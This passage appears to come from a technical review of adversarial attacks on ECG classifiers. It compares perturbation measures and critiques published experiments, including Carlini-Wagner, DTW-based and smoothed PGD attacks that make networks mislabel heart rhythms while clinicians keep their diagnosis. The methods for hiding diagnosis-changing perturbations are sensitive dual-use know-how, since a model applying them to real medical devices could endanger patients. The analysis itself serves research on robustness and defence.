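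Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) give a more extreme example in *TSFool*, where they changed one pixel of a photograph and one sample of an ECG by 37.72% each. The altered pixel is hard to find, but the altered sample is obvious. This is partly because the ECG has only 96 samples, while a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels. Chen and colleagues' comparison avoids that problem because it draws the same arrays both ways.

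### Smoothness

To keep the altered trace close to the shape of the original, Chen and colleagues measure how much the differences between neighbouring samples of δ vary:

d_smooth(δ) = var(δ₂ − δ₁, δ₃ − δ₂, …, δₙ − δₙ₋₁)

The computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples. In their test, each iteration took 0.05 seconds of processor time, the same as with L2.

The table gives the metric's value for six changes to the 9,000-sample ECG, each with an RMS of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 9.49.

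| Change to the recording | Smoothness cost |
|---|---|
| Samples move alternately up and down by 0.1 | 0.04 |
| One sample moves by 9.49 | 0.02 |
| First half moves down by 0.1, second half up by 0.1 | 0.0000044 |
| A wave that repeats once per second | 0.0000044 |
| A straight ramp from −0.17 to 0.17 | 0 |
| Every sample moves up by 0.1 | 0 |

L2 is the same for these changes, while the smoothness metric is about 9,000 times as large for the jagged ripple as for the slow wave. But the smoothness metric has the same value for the sudden jump halfway through the recording as for the wave, because it averages 8,999 differences and only one of them is large. The longer the recording, the less an isolated jump raises the metric.

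Chen and colleagues write that when the cost is zero, δ should be a constant. The variance is zero whenever all the differences are equal, though, and that is true of any straight line. In the four-sample example, where the correct class leads by 1 and the weights are (4, −2, 2, −1), consider the ramp

δ = (−3, −1, 1, 3) / 11

This change lowers the lead by (12 − 2 − 2 + 3)/11 = 1, just enough to reach the decision boundary. Its neighbouring samples all differ by 2/11, so its smoothness penalty is zero, but its L2 norm is 0.41, about twice the minimum of 0.2. Subtracting the mean leaves it unchanged because its mean is already zero.

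Like this ramp, any straight line that reaches the boundary has no smoothness penalty, however steep or far from zero it is, so the penalty alone does not favour a small one. The smallest such line in the example has an L2 norm of 0.35.

Adding an L2 term settles the choice. Chen and colleagues tested the combination

d_smooth(δ) + k‖δ‖₂², with k = 0.01

In the four-sample example, the best perturbation under this measure has an L2 norm of 0.34, only slightly less than that of the smallest straight-line perturbation. A weight of 0.01 is too low to bring the norm close to 0.2.

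On a real ECG the same weight has the opposite effect, because the variance is an average and the squared L2 norm is a sum. For 9,000 samples, d_smooth is at most about 0.00044‖δ‖₂², which is 4% of the weighted L2 term. The combined measure as printed should therefore give almost the same perturbations as L2 alone, but Chen and colleagues found clear differences. Their code may average the squares instead of summing them, or the search may stop before it reaches the minimum. Either way, an attacker has to choose k for the recording length.

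### Frequency-band limits

The smoothness metric is close to a squared L2 norm that gives high frequencies much more weight than low ones. Taking differences between consecutive samples multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency f by 2 sin(πf/r), where r is the sampling rate. At a sampling rate of 300 Hz, this factor is 0.02 for a wave at 1 Hz and 2 for a wave at 150 Hz, the highest frequency the recording can represent.

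A band limit forbids certain frequencies altogether. Chen and colleagues use one in a version of their attack where the recorder filters the altered signal before the classifier receives it. ECG recorders commonly remove slow drift below 0.05 Hz and interference from the mains supply at 50 or 60 Hz, so any part of δ at those frequencies is wasted. The attack converts δ to frequencies with a Fourier transform, sets the forbidden ones to zero and converts the result back:

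h(δ) = F⁻¹( m · F(δ) )

Here F is the Fourier transform and m is a mask of ones and zeros. With the fast Fourier transform, computing this measure takes time proportional to n log n, little more than L2 takes.

The mask removes some of the changes that the smoothness measure does not penalize. It removes a constant offset completely, and about 61% of the energy of a straight ramp that spans 30 seconds. It does not limit the size of a perturbation, so an attacker still needs a norm or another measure alongside it. A 30-second recording at 300 Hz has 4,501 separate frequencies, and a mask that removes only slow drift and exactly 50 and 60 Hz blocks four of them, so a jagged perturbation passes almost unchanged.

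### Wasserstein distance

Smoothness and band limits both look at δ on its own. The Wasserstein distance instead compares the original and altered signals as if each were a pile of material spread along the time axis, and measures the work it takes to rearrange one into the other. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, applied it to ECGs. For a single channel it has a direct formula:

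d_W(x, x′) = Σᵢ | Σⱼ≤ᵢ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) |

The inner sum is the running total of the difference up to sample i. Suppose a peak of height 1 moves from the third sample to the second, so that x = (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes x′ = (0, 1, 0, 0). The running totals are 0, −1, 0 and 0, and the distance is 1. If the peak moves by ten samples, the distance is 10, while the squared L2 distance is 2 in both cases.

Strictly, the formula applies to pairs of distributions with no negative values and equal totals. An ECG has negative values, and a perturbation can change its total. Applied directly to the samples, the formula sums the absolute values of the running total of δ. In the alternating ripple of 0.1, each upward change cancels the downward change next to it, so the running total never exceeds 0.1 and the distance for 9,000 samples is 450. Raising every sample by 0.1 gives a distance of about 4 million. A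 Wasserstein limit on its own therefore favours the jagged changes that the smoothness metric penalises most.

The four-sample example shows how much the smallest perturbation depends on the measure. Each row of the table gives the smallest perturbation that just reaches the decision boundary under one measure. For smoothness, many perturbations tie at zero, and the table shows the ramp.

| Measure minimised | δ | L2 norm | Smoothness | Wasserstein |
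|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.16, 0.08, −0.08, 0.04) | 0.20 | 0.028 | 0.52 |
| L∞ | (−0.11, 0.11, −0.11, 0.11) | 0.22 | 0.044 | 0.22 |
| Smoothness | (−0.27, −0.09, 0.09, 0.27) | 0.41 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Wasserstein | (−0.17, 0.17, 0, 0) | 0.24 | 0.043 | 0.17 |

Wang, Xiong and Lou used the Wasserstein distance in a PGD attack, though it could also replace L2 in a Carlini-Wagner objective. After each gradient step, they clip the signal to an L∞ limit and then run a second gradient descent until the Wasserstein distance is within its own limit. This second descent adds time to every step. In their comparison of two successful perturbations, both with a Wasserstein distance of 0.99, the one made with L∞ clipping is less conspicuous than the one made without it.

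The attack was tested on four kinds of network with five sets of short ECGs from the UCR archive. The main results cover three of the sets, and the highest success rates were 100% on ECG5000, 62% on ECG200 and 74% on ECGFiveDays. ECG5000 has five classes, and the other two sets have two each.

They also report that the Wasserstein attack usually succeeded more often than ordinary PGD at the same scale. They matched the scales by setting PGD's budget to the largest L∞ norm among the Wasserstein examples. Every Wasserstein example therefore lies within PGD's budget, so a perfect search of that budget would succeed at least as often. PGD's lower success rate points to a weakness in its search, and does not show that signals close in Wasserstein distance are more dangerous. In some tests, the Wasserstein attack also succeeded less often when its limits were loosened, which can only happen if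 its search misses perturbations that would work.

### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) goes further than Wasserstein distance in forgiving changes of timing. It stretches either signal along the time axis before comparing them. To compute it for signals x and z, the program fills in a table with a row for each sample of x and a column for each sample of z:

C(i, j) = |xᵢ − zⱼ| + min{ C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) }

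The last cell holds the DTW value. Tracing the choices backwards gives the alignment path, a list of which samples of x the program matched with which samples of z. The program may match one sample with several samples of the other signal.

For x = (0, 0, 1, 0) and z = (0, 1, 0, 0), the best path matches the first two zeros of x with the first zero of z, the two peaks with each other, and the last zero of x with the last two zeros of z. Every matched pair is equal, so the DTW value is 0 even though the signals differ.

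Chen and colleagues cite studies in which dynamic time warping (DTW) matched human judgments of how similar curves are better than Euclidean distance did. For a heart rhythm, however, timing may decide the diagnosis. Irregular intervals between beats are one sign of atrial fibrillation, and Chen and colleagues suggest that cardiologists label ECGs by the intervals between peaks. An attacker who measures the perturbation δ by DTW can change those intervals while adding little or nothing to its measured size. Restricting how far the warping path may stray from the diagonal limits the shift, but someone then has to decide how much shift is harmless.

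DTW is also slow. For two recordings of 9,000 samples, the table has 81 million cells. The minimum in the formula is not differentiable everywhere, so a gradient attack usually replaces it with a smooth approximation:

softmin(a, b, c) = −γ log( e^(−a/γ) + e^(−b/γ) + e^(−c/γ) )

The method with this change is called soft-DTW, and a smaller γ brings the result closer to the true minimum. In Chen and colleagues' test, soft-DTW took 12.28 seconds of processor time per iteration, compared with 0.05 seconds for L2 or smoothness. Each perturbation needed hundreds of iterations. At 300 iterations, one perturbation would take about an hour, and the 600 they made with each metric for a study of human viewers would take 26 days. They left soft-DTW out of their main tests. In the one example they plotted, it produced suspicious spikes.

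### Random alignment paths

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, avoid the cost by choosing an alignment path P at random and keeping it fixed. They call the method DTW-AR. The distance along the path is

dist_P(x, x′) = Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈P |xᵢ − x′ⱼ|

DTW is the minimum of this sum over all paths, so the sum along any one path is an upper bound on DTW. Computing the sum along one path takes time proportional to the length of the signal. The diagonal path, which matches samples taken at the same time, gives the ordinary sample-by-sample distance.

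The attack keeps the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, with κ = 5, and adds

α₁ · dist_P(x, x′) − α₂ · dist_diagonal(x, x′)

Belkhouja and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 in their attacks. The second term is subtracted, so the loss falls as the signal moves away from x in the ordinary sense, and the method searches for signals that an L2 attack would not find. With equal weights, the two terms can cancel. If the path matches a sample of a single-channel signal only once, then beyond a certain point, moving that sample further raises both distances equally, and the loss no longer limits the change. The attack also does not search for c. It runs for up to 5,000 steps and keeps the result with the lowest distance loss.

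Different random paths lead to different perturbations of the same signal. On the five data sets in the main tests, at least 87% of the results for a given series differed from all the others by more than 0.1 in L2. Belkhouja and colleagues exclude paths that run close to the corners of the table, because these match a few samples of one signal with many of the other, and the altered signal then no longer resembles the original.

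They also claim that minimising the distance along a random path is equivalent to minimising DTW. The distance along any path is an upper bound on the DTW distance, but the two are not equal in general. Take x = (0, 1) and a path that matches x₁ with x′₁, x₂ with x′₁, and x₂ with x′₂. The distance along this path is at least 1, because x′₁ cannot equal both 0 and 1. Leaving the signal unchanged gives a path distance of 1, while its DTW distance from itself is 0. On ECG200, the best alignment did converge to the random path as the attack ran, so the two distances may often be close in practice.

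### What a larger neighbourhood shows

Belkhouja and colleagues' main theoretical argument for DTW is a theorem about neighbourhoods. For a given bound b, the signals within b of x under DTW include all the signals within b under the squared Euclidean distance, and others besides:

{ x′ : DTW(x, x′) ≤ b } ⊃ { x′ : ‖x − x′‖₂² ≤ b }

DTW here adds up squared differences, so it has the same units as squared Euclidean distance. The DTW distance is never larger than the squared Euclidean distance, because the diagonal is one of the paths over which DTW takes the minimum. The shifted peak has a DTW distance of 0 and a squared Euclidean distance of 2, which shows that the DTW neighbourhood is strictly larger.

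An attacker who can search a larger set of signals will do at least as well, whatever the set contains, and doubling the Euclidean bound would also enlarge the set. Showing that DTW is the better measure would require showing that the extra signals keep their true label, because only then is a network wrong to change its answer. The theorem doesn't cover this. A signal whose beats have moved may be close to the original under DTW and still deserve a different diagnosis.

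Belkhouja and colleagues support their choice of DTW with two observations. In a plot of the SC data set, signals of the same class cluster more tightly under DTW than under Euclidean distance. In WISDM, a set of movement recordings, some signals from different classes are within an L2 distance of 2, while FGSM and PGD needed ε of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of series. But a distance of 2 between two such signals means only that one particular change of that size leads from one class to the other, and a perturbation of the same size in another direction need not change the true class.

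The appendix to Belkhouja and colleagues' paper contains a more direct test of whether closeness under DTW guarantees the same label. They classified each series by its nearest neighbour under DTW, a method that would be very accurate if the guarantee held. They did this to justify attacking neural networks instead. The table lists the method's accuracy beside the results of an attack on a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads a series one step at a time. They made the perturbations for that attack on a convolutional network and transferred them to the LSTM without querying it.

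| Data set | Accuracy of nearest neighbour under DTW | LSTM accuracy on clean data | Targeted attack success on the LSTM | Success after training on PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 38% | 26% | 97% | 93% |
| Epilepsy | 56% | 61% | 89% | 75% |
| ERing | 85% | 74% | 98% | 91% |
| Heartbeat | 63% | 73% | 65% | 55% |
| RacketSports | 75% | 86% | 91% | 85% |

On Epilepsy, the nearest neighbour under DTW had the wrong label in 44% of cases, so closeness under DTW is weak evidence about the label in some of these data sets. This does not prove that the attack changes true labels, because the neighbours are natural recordings and may be further away than an adversarial example would be. The AtrialFibrillation row is of little use for judging robustness, because the LSTM misclassified most of the clean recordings.

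On the convolutional network itself, the attack reached every target label for every input in the five data sets. It also remained effective against networks trained on FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner examples, though its success rate was 50% or lower in some cases when Belkhouja and colleagues extended the tests to the full collection of multichannel data sets. They conclude that L2 attacks have blind spots. This conclusion is reasonable but limited, because the α₂ term is designed to steer the attack towards signals unlike those used to train the networks.

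Networks retrained on DTW-AR examples labelled 82% to 99% of new DTW-AR examples correctly, compared with 20% to 52% for networks trained on series with mild random warping. Accuracy on clean Heartbeat recordings rose from 70% to 75%. When scoring the altered signals, Belkhouja and colleagues counted the original recording's label as correct without checking whether it still applied.

### Limits on statistical features

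A different approach gives up comparing samples at all. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, describe TSA-STAT, which accepts an altered signal if a few summary statistics stay close to those of the original:

|Sₖ(x′) − Sₖ(x)| ≤ εₖ for each feature k and each channel

One way to measure a change is to compare the original and altered signals by their mean, standard deviation, RMS, and either skewness (how lopsided the distribution of values is) or kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). One pass over a signal is enough to compute these features. In practice the attack adds the differences in the features to the margin loss as a penalty, with equal weights and κ = 20.

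None of these features depends on the order of the samples, so an ECG with its 9,000 samples shuffled at random has exactly the same mean, standard deviation, RMS, skewness and kurtosis as the original. Belkhouja and Doppa began with a longer list that included autocorrelation, which compares a signal with a delayed copy of itself and does depend on order. They dropped the features whose penalties did not converge well during optimisation. This criterion is convenient, but it does not favour the features that best preserve the signal's appearance or meaning.

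Some of the limits are also redundant. The square of the RMS equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so the RMS adds nothing to the mean and standard deviation. If the classifier normalises each recording, only the limit on skewness or kurtosis has any effect, because an attacker can rescale any altered signal to the original mean and standard deviation without changing the network's input.

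TSA-STAT also changes the form of the perturbation. Instead of adding δ, it applies a polynomial to the signal:

x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

The coefficients can differ from sample to sample. For a single recording, polynomials cannot allow more adversarial examples than additive perturbations, because adding δ = x′ − x produces any x′ that a polynomial can. Belkhouja and Doppa present a theorem that polynomials allow more, but their proof treats δ as a constant that does not depend on x. Polynomials do have an advantage when the attacker wants one transformation for many recordings, because a polynomial, unlike a fixed δ, adapts to each input. On WISDM, polynomials of degree 1 or more worked better than a fixed δ for this purpose, with little improvement from degree 3 onwards.

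The experiments covered nine data sets, including movement recordings, simulated series and pen trajectories, but no ECGs or EEGs. Targeted attacks succeeded at least 70% of the time in most settings. The success rate was lower on two data sets, and on one of these, a set of chlorine measurements, it was about the same as FGSM's. Transfer between models varied widely. Perturbations made using a convolutional network caused an LSTM to predict the target label in 89% of cases on one simulated set, 50% on WISDM and 5.7% on the pen trajectories.

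After training on TSA-STAT examples, one network's accuracy on clean SC data rose from 90% to 97%, and another's on the chlorine data rose from 83% to 96%. Training on FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner examples tended to lower clean accuracy. Belkhouja and Doppa take this as a sign that norm-based attacks change the true label of some signals. The results fit that explanation, but poorly chosen perturbation sizes could have the same effect.

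Belkhouja and Doppa also derive a certificate, a bound within which the label provably stays the same. The procedure repeatedly adds random noise with a shifted mean to a signal and calculates how far the mean can shift before the most common label could change. About 28% of WISDM test signals had a bound of at least 1. They extend the guarantee to any signal whose mean lies within the bound, but this cannot hold because a recording of a different class may have the same mean. The certificate can apply at most to the kind of random noise used to derive it.

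### Distance from the class

Wang, Du and colleagues question whether the smallest change to a recording is the right goal in the first place. A short step across the network's decision boundary may leave a signal looking unusual for its class, while a longer step may end among typical members of it. Their camouflage coefficient measures this. For a signal of class i that the network mislabels as class j, it is

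CC(x′) = ( ‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ ) / ( ‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ )

where mᵢ is the average of all the signals in class i and dᵢ is their average distance from it. If x′ is 1.5 times the usual distance from the centre of its own class and twice the usual distance from the centre of the other, the coefficient is 0.75. A value above 1 means that x′ is relatively closer to the wrong class, and Wang, Du and colleagues then regard the attack as partly failed, because the wrong label is no longer surprising.

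This is the only measure described here that uses the classes directly. Finding the centres takes one pass through a labelled collection of signals. The measure still relies on an ordinary norm, so a shift in time counts as a large change. It also assumes that an average signal is meaningful, which is reasonable for single heartbeats aligned on their peaks. In 30-second ECGs that start at arbitrary moments, the peaks fall at different times and largely cancel out, so the centre of every class is a nearly flat line.

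## Experiments on electrocardiogram classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested the Carlini-Wagner attack on ECGs with three distance measures: the squared L2 norm, the smoothness metric, and a weighted combination of the two. The recordings came from the 2017 PhysioNet competition on atrial fibrillation, whose public dataset contains 8,528 single-lead ECGs in four classes.

### The attack on stored recordings

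In this experiment, the attacker can edit a digital recording before the classifier receives it. (Chen and colleagues also simulated attacks on signals as a device records them, which is harder.)

Chen and colleagues attacked a residual network with 34 layers. Its design comes from a system that sorted 30-second ECGs into 14 classes, but neither that system nor its data were public, so they used an open-source version that other researchers had trained on the PhysioNet recordings. Many of the attacked ECGs were therefore probably in the network's training data.

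They used only recordings that the network labelled correctly, because a recording that it already mislabels would count as a success without any perturbation. From the remaining 6,081, they took the first 360 in each of the three rhythm classes and the first 220 noisy ones. They attacked each recording once for each of the three other labels, making 3,900 targeted attacks for each distance measure.

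| Original label | Target label | L2 | Smoothness | Smoothness and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other rhythm | Normal | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Atrial fibrillation | Normal | 97.22% | 100% | 100% |
| Other rhythm | Atrial fibrillation | 99.44% | 99.72% | 100% |
| Noise | Normal | 99.55% | 100% | 100% |
| The eight remaining pairs | | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages correspond to 31 failures with L2, one with smoothness and none with the combination. The target label was "normal" in 29 of the 31 L2 failures. Getting an arrhythmia classified as a normal rhythm, the error that could leave a patient untreated, was therefore slightly harder than the reverse, but still worked at least 95% of the time.

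The L2 failures probably came more from the settings than from the recordings. Chen and colleagues used the same settings for all three measures, but on a 9,000-sample ECG the L2 penalty is at least 2,250 times the smoothness penalty for the same δ, so the attack needs a much larger trade-off constant c. Successful perturbations existed for all 31 recordings and targets, since the attack found them with the combined measure.

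Success rates near 100% are also less impressive than they look, because nothing limits the size of δ. An attacker could always succeed by choosing δ so that x + δ is another patient's recording with the target label. Chen and colleagues note that an ECG is often as distinctive as a fingerprint, so a system could catch a swapped recording by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones. They argue that their own perturbations leave the patient's pattern largely intact. That is only true if the perturbations are small, but they plot examples without giving an average size.

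### How large the perturbations were

In *Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier*, Lam, Quan and colleagues (2020) reran Chen and colleagues' attack on the same network, whose accuracy they give as 79%. They used 120 pairs of recordings, ten for each combination of original and target label, and compared the results with those of a boundary attack.

A boundary attack is a black-box method that uses only the label the network returns. It starts from a real recording of the target class and moves it towards the original recording in small, partly random steps, keeping a step only if the network still returns the target label. Lam and colleagues smoothed the random part of each step with a filter 41 samples wide, because unsmoothed steps produced visibly jagged traces.

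| Attack | Mean L2 norm | Mean RMS | Mean smoothness cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' white-box attack | 28.49 | 0.30 | 0.0204 |
| Boundary attack | 10.86 | 0.11 | 0.0171 |

The RMS values follow from dividing the L2 norms by √9,000. An RMS of 0.30 is nearly a third of the recording's standard deviation, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10 decibels. It is three times the RMS of a perturbation that moves every sample by 0.1. (The L2 column can't contain squared norms, because a squared norm of 28.49 would allow a smoothness cost of at most 0.013.)

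The boundary attack used much less information about the network, yet its perturbations were on average 62% smaller in L2 and 16% lower in smoothness cost. The white-box attack therefore did not find the smallest perturbation for at least some of the 120 pairs. Lam and colleagues don't say which distance measure they used for the white-box attack. If they used smoothness, the L2 comparison is unfair to that attack, but the boundary attack also had the lower average smoothness cost.

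This result shows in practice that a Carlini-Wagner attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation. It does not show that black-box attacks are stronger in general, because the boundary attack needed an average of 31,564 queries per perturbation, and a longer white-box search or better settings might have matched it.

### What viewers noticed

Chen and colleagues also wanted to know whether people would notice the changes. They recruited 57 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each trial showed an original ECG and two altered versions made with different distance measures, and the participant chose the version closer to the original. Each of the three comparisons had 600 trials, and five people judged every trial, for a total of 9,000 judgements.

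| Comparison | First version wins | Second version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness against L2 | 81.34% | 18.66% |
| Smoothness and L2 against L2 alone | 84% | 16% |
| Smoothness against smoothness and L2 | 59.67% | 40.33% |

A version won a trial if at least three of the five participants chose it, so the 81.34% is the share of trials that the smooth version won. Its share of individual votes was lower, between 64% and 78% according to the paper's breakdown.

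This is good evidence that smooth perturbations look closer to the original than L2 perturbations. In the example Chen and colleagues plot, the L2 version has a series of small peaks that would be almost impossible in a real heart rhythm, while the smooth version changes gradually. The preference for smoothness over the combined measure is weaker, though still unlikely to be chance.

However, the online study doesn't show that the smooth changes are invisible. Participants had to choose one of two altered versions, so they could choose the smooth one even if they could all see that it differed from the original. The study also had no trials in which one of the choices was an unaltered copy, which would have shown how often people could tell an altered ECG from the original.

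A second study tested whether the changes would affect how doctors read the signals. Chen and colleagues chose 12 recordings (six normal, three with atrial fibrillation and three with other rhythms) and made three altered copies of each, one per distance measure. They shuffled the 12 originals and 36 copies and asked three cardiologists to assign each signal to one of the four classes.

All three cardiologists gave every altered copy the same label as its original. Their labels for the originals also matched the database, except that one cardiologist labelled one case of atrial fibrillation as another rhythm. The network mislabelled the altered copies, so at least for these recordings, the perturbations changed the network's classification without changing the diagnosis a specialist would make.

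A cardiologist may notice a change and still keep the original diagnosis. The cardiologists evidently noticed some of the subtle perturbations, because they attributed them to possible instrument noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that the diagnosis did not change because most of the perturbations fell in the valleys between waves rather than at the peaks, whose spacing guides the diagnosis. The results are better evidence that the perturbations did not arouse suspicion than that they were invisible.

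The cardiologists kept the original diagnosis for the L2 copies too, so this study gives no reason to prefer the smoothness metric. Each recording appeared four times, and a cardiologist who recognised a trace could have repeated an earlier answer. The sample is also small. If the true rate of changed diagnoses were 22%, a study of 12 independent recordings would still have about a 5% chance of finding none.

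In a larger check by Lam and colleagues, two physicians, who had labelled all the originals correctly, classified the altered signals from both attacks. Lam and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the physicians' label stayed the same and the network gave the target label. By this standard, Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded for all 120 pairs and the boundary attack for 118 (98.3%). In both failures, the original was an "other rhythm" recording and the target was "noise".

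The boundary attack therefore did slightly worse with the physicians even though its perturbations were smaller on average by both measures. Two failures are too few to establish a real difference, but the result fits Lam and colleagues' suggestion that a doctor looks for particular features of the heartbeat. One of these is the P wave, a small bump before the main spike of a normal beat. It is absent in atrial fibrillation. In one of their examples, the network changed its label for a normal ECG to "other rhythm" after the perturbation made the P waves harder to see, but the physicians could still find them at regular intervals. A small change that completely hides such a feature could affect the diagnosis more than a larger change elsewhere.

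### Smoothing an attack with a fixed budget

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, used a different method to produce smooth perturbations, because they had found that ordinary PGD gives an ECG square-shaped steps that a heart could not produce. They published the work in *Nature Medicine* as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

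Their method, which later papers call smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP), runs PGD on a hidden array θ and smooths it before adding it to the recording:

x′ = x + (1/m) Σᵢ (θ ⊛ Kᵢ)

Each Kᵢ is a Gaussian kernel, a set of bell-shaped weights. The symbol ⊛ stands for convolution, which here replaces each value of θ with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Han and colleagues averaged the results of five kernels, from 5 to 19 samples wide. At 300 Hz, the widest covers about 63 milliseconds.

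Smoothing reduces fast changes in θ much more than slow ones. If θ moves alternately up and down by 0.1, smoothing with these five kernels leaves a ripple about 4% as high. A wave that repeats once per second passes through almost unchanged. PGD computes its gradients through the smoothing, so it can search for slow changes that still fool the network. Running ordinary PGD and smoothing the result afterwards could remove much of the attack's effect.

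Han and colleagues ran 20 steps of ordinary PGD and used the result to start 40 steps on θ. They kept every value of θ between −10 and 10 in input units. Since the kernels only take weighted averages, the final perturbation stays within the same limits.

A Carlini-Wagner attack keeps shrinking the perturbation after the label has changed, whereas PGD's objective does not reward using less than the full budget. Chen and colleagues penalise roughness, so their attack can still produce a jagged section if that helps enough to change the label. Han and colleagues smooth every candidate perturbation, which rules out all but very small jumps between neighbouring samples.

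The attack targeted a 13-layer convolutional network trained on 90% of the public PhysioNet recordings. The network's accuracy was 88% on the remaining 10%. The attack changed the label of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly.

A medical specialist and a specialist in the heart's electrical activity then compared 250 pairs of original and altered ECGs. On average, they judged that both ECGs belonged to the same class in 246.5 pairs and that the class had changed in the other 3.5 (1.4%).

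Han and colleagues also tested directly whether the alterations were visible, which Chen and colleagues had not done. They showed the clinicians 100 pairs of ECGs for each method and asked which ECG in each pair had been altered. The clinicians chose correctly 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smoothed attack. Guessing would give 50%. If a clinician recognises some altered ECGs for certain and guesses on the rest, these results correspond to recognising about nine in ten with ordinary PGD and one in four with the smoothed attack.

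Han and colleagues call the altered ECGs "indistinguishable" from the originals, which is slightly too strong. One specialist identified the altered ECG in 65% of pairs and the other in 59%, and both knew that one ECG in each pair had been altered. A doctor reading a single ECG in a clinic has no original to compare it with and no reason to suspect an attack, so the changes would probably be harder to detect.

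Han and colleagues also showed that ECGs similar to an adversarial ECG often fool the network too. They took one altered ECG, added random noise, smoothed the change again and repeated this 1,000 times. The network mislabelled all 1,000 results. Of the test recordings they had successfully attacked, 87.6% still fooled the network after they added noise. Joining the first half of one adversarial ECG to the second half of another also produced an adversarial ECG if the two traces crossed at the joining point.

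Chen and colleagues' perturbations, made with κ = 0, would probably fool the classifier less often after such changes, because they move a recording just across the decision boundary and a little noise can push it back. Chen and colleagues did not run this test on their stored recordings.

### Why 74% and 100% are not comparable

Both experiments used PhysioNet recordings that the network had labelled correctly, but they differed in many other ways, as the table shows, so their results do not reliably rank the two attacks.

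| | Chen and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Residual, 34 layers | Convolutional, 13 layers |
| Recordings | 360 per rhythm class and 220 noisy ones, probably including training data | Held-out test recordings in roughly their natural proportions |
| Required label | Each of the three wrong labels in turn | Normal for atrial fibrillation, any wrong label for the other classes |
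| Limit on the perturbation | None | At most 10 input units per sample |
| Success | 95% to 100%, depending on the pair and measure | 74% overall |

The limit on perturbation size probably matters most. Han and colleagues' 74% success rate is for one budget, and a larger budget would probably have raised it. Chen and colleagues let δ grow until the label changed, so their success rate mainly measures whether the search worked. But their task was harder in another way, because they required a specific wrong label every time.

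Han and colleagues' overall figure of 74% is also affected by the mix of classes. About 60% of the public recordings are normal, so the figure depends heavily on how easily the attack could change that label. With equal numbers from each class, the same attack on the same network could give a different percentage.

A fair comparison would require running both methods on the same network and recordings, with the same targets, and plotting success against the size of the perturbation. It would also need a neutral measure of size, because measuring smoothness favours one method's objective and measuring the largest change to a sample favours the other's.

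### Later Carlini-Wagner results

Later ECG studies mostly used the Carlini-Wagner attack as one of several attacks to test a defence. Hossain, Kamran and colleagues (2021), in *ECG-ATK-GAN*, applied the L∞ version to single heartbeats from two public collections, MIT-BIH and PTB. They scaled the heartbeats to values between 0 and 1. Each MIT-BIH heartbeat had 280 samples and one of four labels, while PTB heartbeats were labelled as either normal or a heart attack.

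They tried perturbation sizes from 0.001 to 0.1 and kept those that looked realistic to them. They chose 0.1, a tenth of the full scale, for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.01 for FGSM, BIM and PGD. On MIT-BIH, the four networks they compared correctly classified 96.4% to 99.2% of unaltered heartbeats, and 81.2% to 98.8% under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Hossain and colleagues had trained all four networks on attacked heartbeats as well as clean ones, so these figures don't show how often the attacks would succeed against ordinary networks. A network can learn to recognise the patterns that a particular attack leaves. On PTB, one network was even slightly more accurate under the Carlini-Wagner attack (80.9%) than without it (79.8%), which would be very odd if the attack had exploited that network's own weaknesses.

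Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification*, ran the attack on 12-lead recordings, the standard type in hospitals. Their data came from CPSC2018, a collection with nine classes, and the test set had 50 recordings from each class. They used eight of the 12 leads on the grounds that the other four can be calculated from them. (They name V3 to V6 as the redundant leads, but these are separate measurements on the chest. The four leads that can be calculated are III, aVR, aVL and aVF, which come from the limb electrodes.)

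One network had a design and training method meant to resist attacks. With 100 iterations of the Carlini-Wagner attack, its accuracy on the 12-lead recordings fell from 84.89% (382 of 450 correct) to 60.89% (274 of 450). Its accuracy on single MIT-BIH heartbeats fell from 92.44% to 86.25%.

Most of the 12-lead recordings kept their correct label, which looks far better for the network than the near-total failure in Chen and colleagues' 2019 experiment, but the reason is unclear. A working Carlini-Wagner attack with no limit on perturbation size should change almost every label, even on a robust network, where it would need larger perturbations. Either the attack had a limit that the paper doesn't mention, or 100 iterations were too few.

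Chen, Si and colleagues also don't report the size of the perturbations, the confidence κ or whether the attacks were targeted. The 60.89% therefore shows that the attack can still worsen the performance of a hardened 12-lead classifier, but it gives little indication of how large a perturbation is needed.

A limited search found no ECG study from 2025 or 2026 that reports a Carlini-Wagner attack, on either 12-lead recordings or pretrained models. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, used Han and colleagues' smoothed attack on PTB-XL, a large public collection of 12-lead ECGs. The attack lowered an ordinary 18-layer residual network's F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases that are detected, from 0.796 to 0.532. On a second collection, not used in training, the score fell from 0.546 to 0.392.

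In *SCAR*, a paper from the same month, Jia and Liao (2025) looked for a universal perturbation, a single δ that works on many people's ECGs. They report that a typical limit on visible noise, such as 10 microvolts, is too strict for this because heartbeats vary so much between people. A Carlini-Wagner attack on a stored recording avoids the problem by computing a separate δ for each ECG.

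## Experiments on brain-signal models

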